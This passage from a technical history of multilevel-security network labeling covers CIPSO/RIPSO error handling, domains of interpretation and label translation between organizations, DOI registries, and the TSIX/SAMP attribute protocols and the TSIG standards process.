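| Label on the error message | the port's minimum level and a preset authority field | the label of the rejected packet |

Type 12 means "parameter problem". Type 3 with code 9 or 10 means that an administrator has prohibited communication with the network or the host.

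The last row of the table causes most of the problems. Host A sends a packet labeled (5, {0, 9, 200}) to host B, whose port has the range from the worked case. B discards the packet and prepares an error message, which under CIPSO must also have the label (5, {0, 9, 200}). But the error message is an outgoing packet, so B tests it against the port's range. The message fails for the same reason as the original packet, and B discards it too. B also discards both packets if it doesn't know the label's domain of interpretation, because it cannot tell whether the label is within any range.

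The IETF was aware of this. Its draft lets a host skip the error message when the label itself is the problem, and says the outcome is the same in most cases. The draft has no rule for a packet that lacked a required label, which leaves B with no label to copy.

The user on host A sees only a connection attempt that times out, as it would if a cable were broken or a machine were switched off. StJohns and colleagues warned that this may make faults in labeled networks harder to identify, and that even an error message that does leave the host may fail a label check farther along.

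RIPSO avoids this problem by giving the error message a label that the port is allowed to send, but the label must be configured correctly. In TCPware, the administrator sets the error label by hand, and the default is Unclassified. If the outgoing range is Secret to Top Secret, an error message labeled Unclassified or Confidential cannot be sent. TCPware prints a warning about the mismatch when the administrator enters the settings.

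An Unclassified error message about a Top Secret packet also leaks a little information to a lower level. A malicious Top Secret program could provoke errors in a pattern that encodes a message, and an Unclassified program that received the errors could decode it. CIPSO prevents this by requiring an error message to carry the label of the packet that caused it.

Implementers disagreed about how much this risk matters. StJohns and colleagues prohibited error messages for packets that fail the label checks on arrival, and recommended that the receiver log each one as a security fault. Sun Microsystems permitted replies by default, reasoning that they "reveal little useful information" and are a healthy part of networking, and offered a strict mode that suppresses them when the label is out of range. IBM's *netrule Command*, part of the documentation for its AIX operating system, describes a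 switch that turns the error responses on or off. On a mixed network, an administrator can therefore infer almost nothing from the absence of an error message about why a packet was lost, and has to check the receiving host. TCPware, for example, counts the packets it has refused as out of range separately from those that lacked a required label.

The code that sends error replies also rarely runs. Linux answers an out-of-range packet with an error built from that packet's IP options, including its label. Nazarov (2019) reported in *Kernel memory corruption in CIPSO labeled TCP packets processing* that building this reply could corrupt kernel memory. Linux 3.18 had moved the stored header information for TCP packets, but the error routine still read it from the old location. The kernel now rereads the options from the packet before replying.

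### Servers with clients at several labels

An ordinary server process can serve clients at only one label, because a packet's label normally has to equal the receiver's. StJohns and colleagues required every TCP connection to keep the same label throughout. The label also helps identify the connection, so two connections with the same addresses and port numbers can coexist if their labels differ. The original TCP specification identified connections by addresses and port numbers alone, which StJohns and colleagues called a technical error.

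A host can serve several labels by running a copy of the server at each one. IBM's *ebind Subroutine* documents an AIX function that attaches a program to a port number at one label, so several programs can share the number and each receives only connections at its own label. This is simple, but it needs a running process for every label in use.

Trusted IRIX starts each copy of a service only when it is needed. The Unix program inetd waits for requests on behalf of many services and starts the right one when a request comes in. SGI's version accepts requests at any label and starts the service at the caller's label. A remote login request at Secret starts a login service at Secret, and the operating system applies its usual rules to that process, so the service needs no code for handling labels.

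The arrangement requires trust in the programs that inetd starts, most of which run with full administrative rights. Trusted IRIX therefore lets inetd start only programs whose files have the lowest administrative label, which marks them as part of the trusted system. SGI warned that an administrator who gives this label to untrustworthy software can open the system to attack.

Starting services at the caller's label also restricts users. A user working at Secret who logs in to another machine gets a Secret session there and cannot choose a different label. If the user's clearance on the second machine is only Confidential, the login fails.

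Other services must run continuously and handle all labels in one process. On Trusted IRIX these include the NFS file service and the mail program sendmail, which SGI modified to enforce the label rules themselves. Mail keeps its sender's label, and a recipient working at another label is not notified that it exists. On Solaris, a program with the right privilege can open a "multilevel port", a port number that accepts connections at every label allowed for its address. Oracle's *Solaris Trusted Extensions Developer's Guide* urges extreme caution with these ports, because the server program has to enforce the policy. The operating system's label checks, which contain bugs in ordinary servers, cannot stop a bug in this kind of server from sending Secret data to an Unclassified client.

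Such a bug could arise in labeling the reply. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide* explains that a server on a multilevel port normally replies at its own label, but with a further privilege it replies at the label of the last message it received. If the server reads a Secret request and then an Unclassified one before answering the first, the Secret answer could go out as Unclassified. The later Trusted Extensions software automatically gives a TCP reply the label of its request. UDP has no connections to fix the label, so StJohns and colleagues made the trusted part of the system responsible for labeling each packet correctly.

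Many background services were never adapted. On Trusted IRIX, the programs that exchange routes and synchronize clocks have to run at the same label on every machine, or they cannot reach each other. SGI relied on synchronized clocks to order audit records from different machines, so a time service running at the wrong label could leave an investigator unable to tell which event came first.

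## Agreeing on what the numbers mean

Host B's checks compare the level in a packet with the levels allowed on the port. They protect data only if both hosts use each number for the same level, which a correctly written CIPSO option does not guarantee. Ross and colleagues describe one host that stores Top Secret as 5 and another that stores it as 61. The second host can decode a packet with level 5, but it has either no level with that number or a different one.

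### Domains of interpretation

CIPSO packets carry numbers because names would take too much space, so each host needs a table that maps the numbers to names. All the systems in a domain of interpretation (DOI) share one table. In the IETF draft, an authority for the domain writes the table and distributes it to the domain's hosts. One authority may use 5 for Unclassified and another may use 1, so the packet includes a DOI number that identifies the sender's table.

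Sending names instead of numbers would not solve the problem. StJohns and colleagues point out that "Secret" has no meaning until the reader knows whose Secret it is, since NATO, the US Department of Energy and a private company would each release such data to different people. They extended the Bell-LaPadula model to make labels from different domains always incomparable, even if their levels and categories match. A process in one domain therefore may not read data from another unless somebody translates the label.

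Most hosts translate between the domain's numbers and their own internal format, and programs may add another translation. Ross and colleagues found that the Sybase Secure SQL Server replaced the 17-byte labels of Trusted Solaris with its own four-byte identifiers. If a record were copied between two such databases, its label would be converted four times, and an error in any conversion would change the label.

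The IETF required a host to support only one DOI, though it recommended several. StJohns and colleagues require at least two for CALIPSO, because a network whose machines can each handle only one DOI at a time cannot move to a new table without an interruption. Many networks also carry traffic from two DOIs on the same link. A British military network in a NATO deployment, for example, might use a UK DOI between British systems and a NATO DOI for everyone else, with a separate permitted range for each.

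### The same number with different meanings

SGI's manual for Trusted IRIX gives an example of what happens when groups with different tables connect their networks. Groups A and B use the same four military levels but number them differently. Group C is a company with its own levels.

| Number | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unclassified | not used | Public |
| 10 | Confidential | Unclassified | Company Confidential |
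| 20 | Secret | Confidential | Management Only |
| 30 | Top Secret | Secret | Directors Only |
| 40 | not used | Top Secret | not used |

A computer in group A sends a Secret file labeled with the number 20. Group B uses 20 for Confidential, so anyone in B with a Confidential clearance can open the file. The rule against writing down is meant to prevent this kind of downgrade, but neither host detects a violation because the sending process wrote at its own label and 20 lies within B's range of 10 to 40.

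Traffic from B to A gets labels that are too high. B's Secret files are sent with level 30, which means Top Secret on A, so readers there with a Secret clearance can't open them. Two of the labels fail outright, because B has no level 0 and A has no level 40. These failures are the only visible symptom, and they affect A's least sensitive data and B's most sensitive. Adding the missing numbers would fix them but leave the downgrade of A's data in place.

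Groups A and C have a worse mismatch. All four of A's numbers are valid in C, so C accepts every packet from A, and the company's managers can read A's Secret files. Renumbering cannot fix this, because none of the company's levels corresponds to Secret.

For a computer that handles data from all three groups, SGI suggests one combined hierarchy of nine levels, alternating between the two sets of names: Public, Unclassified, Company Confidential, Confidential and so on up to CEO Only. But Directors Only then dominates Secret, so a company director could read military files. To prevent this, the hierarchy needs at least one category for each organization, so that neither Secret {MILITARY} nor Directors Only {COMPANY} dominates the other.

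Different DOI numbers would have prevented all of these errors, because B and C would have discarded packets with a DOI they did not recognize. Trusted IRIX lacks this protection because it accepts only DOI 3, which stands for whatever table the local machine has. SGI tells administrators to keep every system on the network at 3, so groups A, B and C would all send DOI 3 and accept each other's packets. SGI mainly advises installing the same label table on every machine, which works well while one organization controls them all.

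### Translating a label at a gateway

If two organizations want to keep their own tables, a gateway between them has to translate. The IETF required CIPSO gateways to support this but did not describe how. StJohns and colleagues gave a procedure for CALIPSO that would also work for CIPSO. Suppose group A uses DOI 101, group B uses DOI 102, and a packet with A's level 20 arrives at the gateway.

1. The gateway checks that the incoming port permits DOI 101 and that level 20 is within the port's range for that domain.
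2. It chooses the outgoing DOI, for example from the destination address. Here it is 102.
3. It looks up the label in its table of equivalents and finds that level 20 in DOI 101 is level 30 in DOI 102.
4. If the table has no entry for the label, the gateway discards the packet and logs a security fault.
5. It checks the new label against the outgoing port's range for DOI 102, then forwards the packet.

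The choice of DOI should be reversible, so that the gateway can translate B's reply from 102 back to 101. If the packet fails the final check, the gateway discards it without sending an error message, so the sender again sees only a timeout. The gateway also can't translate a packet protected by IPv6's Authentication Header, because changing the label would make the packet fail authentication at its destination.

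Only the owners of the two domains can supply the table of equivalents. StJohns and colleagues require the owners to agree to the exchange and to give the table to the security administrators on both sides. The agreement may cover only one direction or only some of the labels. The CIPSO draft makes such an agreement harder to reach because it lets each authority keep its mapping secret from everyone outside its domain. If two organizations both do this, they cannot work out which of their labels correspond.

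### When a translation is safe

Bhardwaj and Prasad (2019), in *Only Connect, Securely*, worked out mathematical conditions for exchanging labeled data between organizations. Let α be the table that translates labels from the first domain to the second, and γ the table for the way back. For traffic in one direction, they require the table to preserve dominance:

if x dominates y, then α(x) dominates α(y)

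A table that exchanged Confidential and Secret would fail this test. For traffic in both directions they add a condition on round trips:

γ(α(x)) dominates x, and α(γ(y)) dominates y

Data must never come back with a less restrictive label than it left with. Preserving dominance in each direction does not ensure this. In Bhardwaj and Prasad's example, a college and a university both have tables that preserve dominance, yet information labeled for the college's principal can return with a label that lets the college's faculty read it.

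Agreements that look harmless individually can also combine to allow a prohibited flow. In another of their examples, the college's faculty exchange course material with the university's faculty, and the college's dean of students exchanges grade sheets with the university's dean of colleges. The university lets information flow from its faculty to its dean of colleges. College faculty data can therefore travel through the university to the college's dean of students, a flow the college prohibits internally.

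Merging categories causes a similar problem. Suppose the first domain has the categories FINANCE and R&D, and the second has only BUSINESS. The gateway translates both categories to BUSINESS:

| Label sent | Label in the second domain | Safe label on return |
|---|---|---|
| Secret {FINANCE} | Secret {BUSINESS} | Secret {FINANCE, R&D} |
| Secret {R&D} | Secret {BUSINESS} | Secret {FINANCE, R&D} |
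| Secret {FINANCE, R&D} | Secret {BUSINESS} | Secret {FINANCE, R&D} |

The table preserves dominance, but the second domain's labels don't distinguish a budget from a laboratory report. Anyone there with access to BUSINESS can read both. When a file comes back, the gateway cannot determine which category it had. If it assigned FINANCE, an accountant could open a returned laboratory report. The safe choice is the lowest label that dominates all of the merged ones, which here has both categories. The accountant who sent the budget then can't open the returned copy without a manual downgrade.

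Bhardwaj and Prasad (2020), in *Secure Information Flow Connections*, also require labels to stop rising after the first round trip. The merged example meets this condition, because a second trip leaves {FINANCE, R&D} unchanged. Two gateways would fail it if each raised every label by one level to be safe, and an Unclassified memo would be Top Secret after three crossings.

The error between groups A and B satisfies all of these conditions. A's Confidential, Secret and Top Secret become B's Unclassified, Confidential and Secret, which preserves dominance, and the labels return to A with their original numbers, so round trips also work. These conditions preserve the order of labels within each organization, but someone who knows what each organization requires for a Secret clearance has to decide which labels are equivalent.

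Checking a complete table can also take too long. Bhardwaj and Prasad's check takes time proportional to the number of labels. BLACKER's 8 levels and 16 categories make 8 × 2^16 = 524,288 labels, which is few enough to check easily, but Trusted Solaris had 256 levels and 128 categories, which make 2^136 labels. Bhardwaj and Prasad recommend limiting the agreement to a few labels that both sides use for transfers. Another option is to translate each level and each category separately. This always preserves dominance as long as the level table keeps the levels in order, and an administrator has to review only one line for each level and one for each category. Either organization can later invalidate an agreed translation by changing its own labels.

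### Labels with no counterpart

Refusing a label that has no equivalent is always safe for confidentiality, and it is the default in CALIPSO. StJohns and colleagues prohibit automatic raising or lowering of labels unless a security officer enables it, and they advise against enabling it.

Raising a label can work if the only mismatch is a missing level. British practice had a Restricted level between Unclassified and Confidential, but RIPSO's American list has no such level. A gateway could translate Restricted to Confidential, but by the rule for merged labels, the data would then have to return to the British side as Confidential.

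A missing category is harder to handle because raising the level does not make up for it. The second domain must create a category for the incoming data and restrict who gets it, or the gateway must reject the packet.

Release markings need the opposite treatment from categories. CALIPSO stores both in one bitmap and, like tag 6 of FIPS 188, marks a group that may receive the data with a 0. A gateway must therefore set unmatched release bits to 1, or it would release the data to every group that exists only in the second domain.

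Even without translation, this encoding differs from the rules for paper documents. A member of groups A and B may read a paper document releasable to either group, but on the computer that person's clearance allows access only to data releasable to both. Some sites work around this by giving such users several parallel clearances.

### Products that could not hold each other's labels

Sometimes a label has no counterpart because the receiving product has no room for it. The 1995 survey by Ross and colleagues covered 26 products and gave numerical capacities for 16 of them. The smallest was BLACKER, and the largest was SGI's Trusted IRIX/B, with more than five times as many categories as IBM's MVS/ESA. One product can hold every label of another only if it has at least as many levels and at least as many categories:

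| Product | Levels | Categories | Could hold every label of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini BLACKER | 8 | 16 | none of the others |
| Boeing MLS LAN | 8 | 256 | BLACKER |
| Unisys OS 1100/2200 | 64 | 30 | BLACKER |
| Sun Trusted Solaris | 256 | 128 | BLACKER, Unisys |
| IBM MVS/ESA | 254 | 11,761 | BLACKER, Boeing, Unisys |
| SGI Trusted IRIX/B | 256 | 65,536 | all of the others |

In some pairs, neither system could represent all of the other's labels. Unisys had too few categories for Boeing's labels, and Boeing had too few levels for Unisys's. Trusted Solaris and MVS/ESA had the same problem, although they differed by only two levels, which would rarely have mattered.

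The products also had limits that these figures do not show. AT&T's System V/MLS had 256 levels and 1,024 categories but identified each label by a 16-bit tag, so it could distinguish at most 65,536 labels at a time. Trusted IRIX has special administrative labels that it can send only in SGI's own format. SGI advises users who work at such a label to switch to an ordinary one before using the network.

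Capacity matters only for the labels an organization uses. All six products in the table could handle four levels and ten categories, so two sites with modest needs could avoid the problem by agreeing on a small common set. However, a site that used 17 categories on Trusted Solaris would have to merge or refuse some labels when sending to a BLACKER device.

### Who assigns the numbers

If two organizations choose the same DOI number by accident, their hosts accept each other's packets and misread them, as happens with groups A and C. A central registry prevents this by giving each number to one owner. It can also publish what the labels mean, so organizations with no previous contact can exchange data. Ross and colleagues found that the Defense Department had spent considerable effort on its Common Security Label but had no registry and no organization responsible for one. They recommended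 creating both and estimated that the planning would take eight staff-months.

Alternatively, the parties can agree on numbers between themselves. This suits short projects and closed networks, keeps sensitive category names out of a public list, and avoids the work of registration. The Defense Department wanted a technical review of every registry entry, beyond NIST's general requirements, and Ross and colleagues could not determine who would manage the process.

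Much of the disagreement disappears if the registry assigns only the numbers and leaves the tables private, as the CIPSO draft proposed. Under the draft, organizations were to request a DOI from the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which keeps the lists of numbers used in Internet protocols. Picking DOIs at random would work nearly as well. If 1,000 organizations each picked one of the four billion DOIs this way, the chance that any two would match is about one in 8,600. But administrators tend to keep the default DOI, which is 3 on Trusted IRIX.

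By 1995 the Defense Department had also adopted a design that would need many more registered numbers. Its Goal Security Architecture replaced the ordering of labels with separate information domains, each with a list of members and a single sensitivity. Ross and colleagues suggested putting the domain's number in the DOI field, where it could eventually replace the level and categories. Data could move from one domain to another only if the first had a rule permitting the export and the second had a matching rule permitting the import. There would be no dominance to preserve, but every new combination of attributes would need a new domain.

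The registries that now exist are almost unused. CALIPSO's list of DOIs, which StJohns and colleagues asked IANA to create, dates from April 2009 and was last updated that July. It sets aside about 4.26 billion values for organizations, and none has been assigned. An expert is supposed to review each request, but the post is vacant. The list also reserves about 16.8 million values for private use without registration. If 1,000 organizations each chose one of these at random, the chance that at least two would pick the same one would be about 3 percent.

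NIST planned a registry for FIPS 188 as well. *General Procedures for Registering Computer Security Objects* described a register of unique names for security parameters and algorithms, and NIST required products that followed FIPS 188 to support the registered label sets unless an organization's policy said otherwise. In September 2008, 14 years after the standard, NIST still listed no entries in the register's branch for security labels. The *Computer Security Objects Register* (2016) still operates for other purposes, and its use is voluntary.

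The IETF's *Registry Specification for Mandatory Access Control (MAC) Security Label Formats* created a newer list, of label formats, so that several kinds of label could coexist on one network, initially for the Network File System. The list, IANA's *Security Label Format Selection* (2015), has four active entries, including 256 for CIPSO's bitmap tag and 257 for CALIPSO. A file server can use the number 256 to tell a client how to decode a label, but the list does not cover DOIs, so the two organizations still have to agree on what level 5 means.

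## Sending the other security attributes with TSIX

Suppose host B accepts the label on a packet from host A, and both hosts interpret the label the same way. If the packet contains a request to delete a file, B must still determine which user sent the request, whether the user's program has a privilege that overrides the normal rules, and whose name to record in the audit log. On a single computer, the kernel keeps this information with each process. A standard CIPSO or RIPSO label has no field for any of it, so it does not reach B.

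TSIX is a specification for sending such facts, called security attributes, along with the data. TSIG, the association of vendors that developed CIPSO, wrote it so that multilevel systems from different makers could work together. The sources expand the name differently, though they all refer to the same specification. SGI uses "Trusted Security Information Exchange", while Ross and colleagues use "Trusted System Interoperability for UNIX". Oracle adds "for Restricted Environments", abbreviates the result to TSIX(RE), and varies the other words from one manual to the next.

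### What the receiving host needs to know

Oracle lists eleven attributes that a message from Trusted Solaris takes from the process that sends it. Other systems have similar lists. These are the attributes that matter most to a receiving host:

| Attribute | What the receiving host can do with it |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity label | apply mandatory access control |
| Clearance | find the highest label at which the sender may work |
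| User and group IDs | apply file permissions and access control lists |
| Privileges | decide whether the sender may override a rule |
| Audit ID | record which person logged in |
| Session and process IDs | match log entries on the two machines |

The audit ID differs from the user ID when somebody switches accounts. If Mary logs in to host A, switches to the administrator account and then connects to host B, B should check the administrator's permissions but record Mary's name in its log.

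User identity can also decide whether data gets through. On Trusted IRIX, a program's network connection can have its own access control list. Data must have the same label as the receiving process, and the sender's user ID must be on the list. Without the user ID, the kernel could check only the label.

According to the *nix Documentation Project's *trusted_networking*, SGI adopted TSIX because the 40 octets of option space in the IPv4 header cannot hold all the attributes of a remote user. In Trusted Solaris 8, according to Oracle, a label takes 36 octets in the system's internal format, a clearance another 36, the privileges 16 and the additional audit information 24, for a total of 112 octets.

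### From the handshake to the data

TSIX solves the space problem by moving the attributes out of the IP header. It puts them after the TCP or UDP header, directly in front of the data:

```
IP header and options | TCP or UDP header | SAMP header and attributes | data
```

SAMP, the Security Attribute Modulation Protocol, defines the header and the list of attributes. The network carries them as part of the data. The sending host's operating system adds them and the receiving host's operating system removes them, so ordinary programs never see them. SAMP works at the session layer, above TCP and UDP and below the application.

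A companion protocol, the Security Attribute Token Mapping Protocol (SATMP), replaces each attribute with a 32-bit number called a token. The *nix Documentation Project's *satmp*, another SGI manual page, divides SATMP into a handshake, a token mapping exchange and a token resolution exchange. A connection from host A to host B goes roughly like this:

1. Each host looks up the other in a table that its administrator has filled in. The table gives the attributes that the other host must supply and any defaults for missing ones.
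2. The hosts perform the SATMP handshake. For each required attribute, they look for a domain of translation (DOT) that both of them know.
3. A converts its attributes into tokens that B can use.
4. A puts the SAMP header and the tokens in front of the data and sends the packet.
5. B removes the header, translates the tokens into its own internal values and checks them against its rules.
6. If the checks succeed, B gives the data to the receiving program.

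A DOT is a set of translation tables for one attribute. For sensitivity labels, it does the same job as CIPSO's domain of interpretation. For user IDs, it can match accounts that have different names on two systems. In SGI's example, the user "darius" on one machine is "dcouch" on the other. SGI says large sites rarely need this because they usually give each person the same ID everywhere.

Trusted IRIX writes each attribute as text, such as "TOP SECRET", and then converts the text to a token. Matching labels by name prevents one group's Secret from arriving as another group's Confidential when the groups number their levels differently. Oracle recommends TSIX when two Trusted Solaris machines have the same label names but different binary values. Organizations that use the same name for different levels still need separate domains.

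A token is also the same size for every label. The label with 16 scattered categories that fits no standard CIPSO tag would take four octets in a SAMP header, the same as plain Unclassified. But a token has no meaning outside the exchange that created it, so a router between the two hosts can't interpret it and still needs a label in the IP header.

### TCP, UDP and missing attributes

UDP packets are independent, so each one must carry its own SAMP attributes. With TCP, the hosts exchange the full set when the connection opens, before the application gets control. The receiving host then maintains a composite set for the connection, which combines the latest values it has received with defaults for any attributes the sender did not supply. It uses this set to make access decisions.

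If the attributes on a new TCP connection are outside the range of the receiving process, Trusted IRIX resets the connection. The server program receives no notice of the attempt, and the client gets the message "connection closed by remote host". This is more helpful than the timeout that usually follows a CIPSO refusal, because it shows the user that the other machine is running. But the message does not identify the attribute at fault, and a packet whose IP option fails the label check is still dropped without an error message.

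Many hosts can't supply every attribute, so the receiver takes the missing ones from its own tables. In SGI's example, the administrator chooses to treat traffic from an unlabeled host as unclassified, of low integrity, and sent by the user "guest" with no privileges. Trusted IRIX and Trusted Solaris 8 search their tables in opposite orders, as they do for implicit labels, but here the order can affect the user ID as well as the label.

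If a required attribute has neither a received value nor a default, Trusted IRIX drops the UDP packet or closes the TCP connection. If the two hosts find no common DOT for a required attribute and have no default for it, they cannot communicate.

Defaults let a server accept traffic with missing attributes, but the server loses information. If it assigns "guest" to everybody on host A, it can still protect its files by giving guests few rights, but its audit log can't show which of A's users did something. An administrator who wants individual accountability has to make the user and audit IDs mandatory and accept that some hosts won't be able to connect.

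Accepting privileges requires more caution than accepting the other attributes, because it lets another machine's administrator decide who may override the receiving host's security rules. Trusted Solaris 8 therefore lets the receiving host's administrator list the privileges that a TSIX host may use. For unlabeled hosts, which send no privileges, the administrator can assign "forced" privileges that let them perform specific functions.

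### The programming library

Most programs can ignore TSIX, because the kernel attaches the attributes of the sending process automatically. A server that handles many users at several labels needs to read the attributes and sometimes change them. TSIG defined a library for this, with function names that begin with "t6".

To send a message with different attributes, a Trusted Solaris program calls `t6alloc_blk` to reserve memory for the attributes it will set. It sets each value with `t6set_attr`, then calls `t6sendto` to send the message and attributes together. The receiving program calls `t6recvfrom` to get both and `t6get_attr` to extract a single attribute.

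A program can also set attributes on the connection, and they apply to every message sent over it. These attributes override those of the process, and attributes set on an individual message override both.

Reading attributes requires no privilege, but changing them does:

| Change to an outgoing message | Privilege in Trusted Solaris 8 |
|---|---|
| a label that dominates the existing one | `net_upgrade_sl` |
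| a label that does not dominate it | `net_downgrade_sl` |
| the clearance | `net_setclr` |
| the user or group ID | `net_setid` |
| the privileges sent with the message | `net_setpriv` |

In one of Oracle's examples, a process running at Confidential sends "Hello World!" with the label and clearance Top Secret. It needs the privilege `net_upgrade_sl` to change the label and `net_setclr` to change the clearance. Changing only the label would not work, because the clearance must dominate the label and no privilege overrides this requirement. No privilege lets a process send a message outside the label ranges of the source, the destination or the next machine on the route, either. A program may send only privileges that it is permitted to use.

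Oracle does not include the audit ID among the attributes that the library can change. A server can use a client's user ID when it contacts a third machine, but the audit ID is still the server's own. To trace an entry in the third machine's log to the client, an investigator has to combine that log with the server's.

TCP delivers a stream of bytes without preserving message boundaries, so a program needs to know which bytes a set of attributes belongs to. `t6peek_attr` returns the attributes of the next byte, so a server can check its label before reading the data. `t6last_attr` returns the attributes of the last byte read. A server can also ask to receive attributes only when they change, which avoids handling the same values with every message.

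The library works with any host type, including hosts that do not use TSIX. If an attribute did not arrive with a message, the call returns the default from the local tables. This makes programs simpler to write, but the programmer has to remember that the user ID the call returns may be a default set by an administrator and not the sender's actual ID.

SGI implemented the same library in Trusted IRIX. The *nix Documentation Project's *libt6* recommends the library's functions for portability, because they hide the operating system and the protocol from the application. Programs still needed small changes to move between Trusted Solaris and Trusted IRIX. The header file was in a different directory on each system. On Trusted IRIX, a program also had to switch on the security extensions with `t6ext_attr` before it called anything else, while on Trusted Solaris they were on by default. SGI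 also warned that some attributes depend on policies that not every system has.

### DNSIX and the vote on MaxSix

TSIG received its charter in April 1990. Ross and colleagues name 13 participants: Argus, Cray, Data General, Digital, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, HFSI, IBM, Oracle, Santa Cruz Operations, SecureWare, Sequent and Sun. Many of these companies also formed a consortium called Project MAX, which paid for a shared implementation, MaxSix. A vendor could build MaxSix into its own system instead of writing the network code from a specification.

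The Defense Intelligence Agency had an older scheme called DNSIX. Version 2.1 defined a label much like RIPSO's and a handshake for opening a session. In MaxSix's DNSIX mode, the handshake transmits no attributes. In 1992 the agency was looking for a design for version 3.0, and the candidates included MaxSix and one submission each from Addamax and Digital.

TSIG's working group on sessions met that July. According to Barlow's *Minutes of the Trusted Sessions Working Group (TSESS)*, the group had written a general framework, and the supporters of each competing design were writing a "profile" to show how it fitted into the framework. At first the group approved the framework, the MaxSix profile, a profile for commercial systems and a document on a related exchange service called TREES.

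Paul Vasquez of the DIA then reported that the agency had sent the MaxSix documents to 22 vendors and that only IBM and Digital had returned comments. The agency did not intend to distribute the two rival proposals, so anyone who wanted to compare them had to ask Addamax and Digital for copies.

Vasquez listed few requirements for version 3.0. It had to support RIPSO, while a programming interface and token mapping were desirable but optional. The agency had also dropped its demand for compatibility with version 2.1, because no DIA site had it installed. A new design could therefore have met the agency's requirements without the programming interface or token mapping, the two parts of TSIX that did most to help different makers' systems and programs work together.

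The group now decided that a separate profile for every possible submission would not produce a single standard. It withdrew its earlier approval and voted on each document:

| Document | Yes | No | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Commercial profile | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| MaxSix profile | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| TREES | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Barlow interpreted the vote against MaxSix as a decision to wait for DNSIX 3.0, and the group reserved the right to reconsider. Barlow was standing in for the planned chair and worked for Digital, which had a competing proposal. But nobody supported the MaxSix profile, so the result did not depend on one vote.

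TSIG's full meeting accepted the other documents by 14 votes to 1, with 7 abstentions. Some members objected that profiles still did not guarantee that all secure systems could work together. The objection was reasonable, because two products could follow the framework using different profiles and share no session protocol.

The vendors later moved toward common protocols. By 1995 MaxSix had a TSIX mode that used SAMP. Digital's *ULTRIX MLS+ Trusted Worksystem Software*, a product description from June 1996, reports that TSIG had published its own version of the DNSIX 3.0 specifications and that Digital's system used SAMP and SATMP. Digital had therefore adopted TSIG's protocols, even though it had submitted its own design four years earlier.

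### MaxSix in 1995

Ross and colleagues described MaxSix in their 1995 survey. It could communicate with many kinds of hosts because it supported six protocols for labels at the network layer:

| Network protocol | Attributes it could carry |
|---|---|
| unlabeled | none |
| ripso, dnsix | sensitivity label |
| cipso, msix_1.0 | sensitivity label, information label, privileges, user ID, login user ID, group ID |
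| msix | the same, plus a session ID |

The login user ID is the same as the audit ID. An information label describes a file's contents for its users and is not used in access decisions. The additional attributes listed for cipso need tags beyond the standard ones for sensitivity labels, and both hosts have to agree on the extra tags in advance.

MaxSix offered three choices at the session layer, and each worked only with certain network protocols:

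| Session protocol | What it did | Network protocols allowed |
|---|---|---|
| standard | nothing | all six |
| dnsix | handshake only | dnsix |
| tsix | handshake, then attributes in SAMP | cipso, ripso, dnsix |

These tables allow ten combinations, and two communicating hosts had to use the same one. To set up communication with a remote host, an administrator had to identify the interface, enter the host's address and label range, choose the required attributes and their defaults, select both protocols and limit the privileges that remote clients could use. The remote host needed corresponding settings for the first host. Ten machines with individual entries for each other would need 90 entries in all. Trusted IRIX and Trusted Solaris supported wildcard entries, which could reduce the work if neighboring machines had similar settings.

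Ross and colleagues give an example of why labels at both layers helped. Two MaxSix hosts are on opposite sides of a router that supports only RIPSO. The administrators set both hosts to use ripso at the network layer so the router can check each packet. RIPSO carries only a sensitivity label, but the hosts also use tsix, which sends the sensitivity label, information label, privileges, user ID, login user ID, group ID and session ID in the SAMP header. The router forwards these attributes as ordinary data.

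With RIPSO's basic option, the router would read "Secret" while the receiving host would read "Secret {R&D}". The router could keep Secret traffic off an Unclassified network, but only the end hosts could enforce the category. The arrangement also relies on the sending host to write matching labels, since the router cannot compare them.

The msix and msix_1.0 protocols negotiated tokens at the network layer. TSIG was moving all token negotiation to the session layer, and MaxSix was phasing out both protocols. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Installation and Configuration* for version 7 still includes an MSIX setting for older hosts running Trusted Solaris 1.2. Oracle's list for version 8 includes TSIX but not MSIX.

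### What remained tied to one maker

A common header did not require systems to have the same attributes. The manuals for three products that used SAMP show how much the lists varied:

| Attribute | SGI Trusted IRIX | Trusted Solaris 8 | Digital ULTRIX MLS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity label | yes | yes | yes |
| User, group and audit IDs | yes | yes | yes |
| Privileges | yes | yes | yes |
| Clearance | yes | yes | not listed |
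| Integrity label | yes | not listed | not listed |
| Information label | no | not listed | yes |

Privileges are on all three lists, but they were the hardest attribute to translate because each vendor divided the administrator's powers differently. SecureWare's CMW+ had more than 30 privileges. Trusted Solaris had a separate privilege for each kind of change to a message, while Trusted IRIX used one capability, `CAP_NETWORK_MGT`, for programs that enforce the network policy themselves. If a table mapped that capability to all the Trusted Solaris network privileges, a program might gain powers it never had on its own host. A stricter table could stop the program from working. SGI concluded that such mappings were often difficult or impossible and that administrators should rely on defaults.

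SGI also had its own IP option, SGIPSO, which is CIPSO with extra tags for integrity labels, user IDs and administrative labels. A later version, SGIPSO2, carries the same information. Neither is part of TSIX. SGI warned that its full set of labels worked only between Trusted IRIX machines, and that the configuration it submitted for government evaluation required the full set. On a mixed network, the administrator had to choose one default integrity label for data from other systems, so a confirmed report and a rumor from those systems would get the same integrity label.

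Other vendors kept private protocols for their own machines. Sun derived one called TSOL from SAMP. It sends attributes in binary form and skips the token exchange, which works if both machines use the same binary values. Data General, a TSIG participant, had a mechanism called Trusted IP, described in its manual page *dn6*. By default, its high-security systems sent each other only the label, the user and group IDs and an authentication ID, and the receiver filled in the rest. The programming library for Trusted IP, documented in *nsec_library*, has entirely different function names from TSIG's t6 library, so a program written for t6 would have needed new network calls to run there.

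File sharing needed more than TSIX could provide. SAMP describes the process that sent a message, whatever the message contains. A client needs the label of each file it opens, but a file server is one process that may hold thousands of files with different labels. The standard Network File System (NFS) had no field for file labels.

TSIG therefore wrote an extension called Trusted NFS. According to the IETF's *tnfs charter*, the server would return a file's security attributes with every call, and the rest of NFS version 2 would stay essentially the same. The IETF set up a working group in July 1991 to turn TSIG's text into a standard. The group planned to test different implementations in 1992 at Connectathon, an event where vendors try out their NFS products together. The IETF's *Concluded WG Trusted Network File Systems (tnfs)* marks only the first milestone, approving the charter and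 reviewing the draft, as done. The test and the request for Draft Standard status were still open when the IETF closed the group in January 1996. Labels later returned to NFS in version 4.2.

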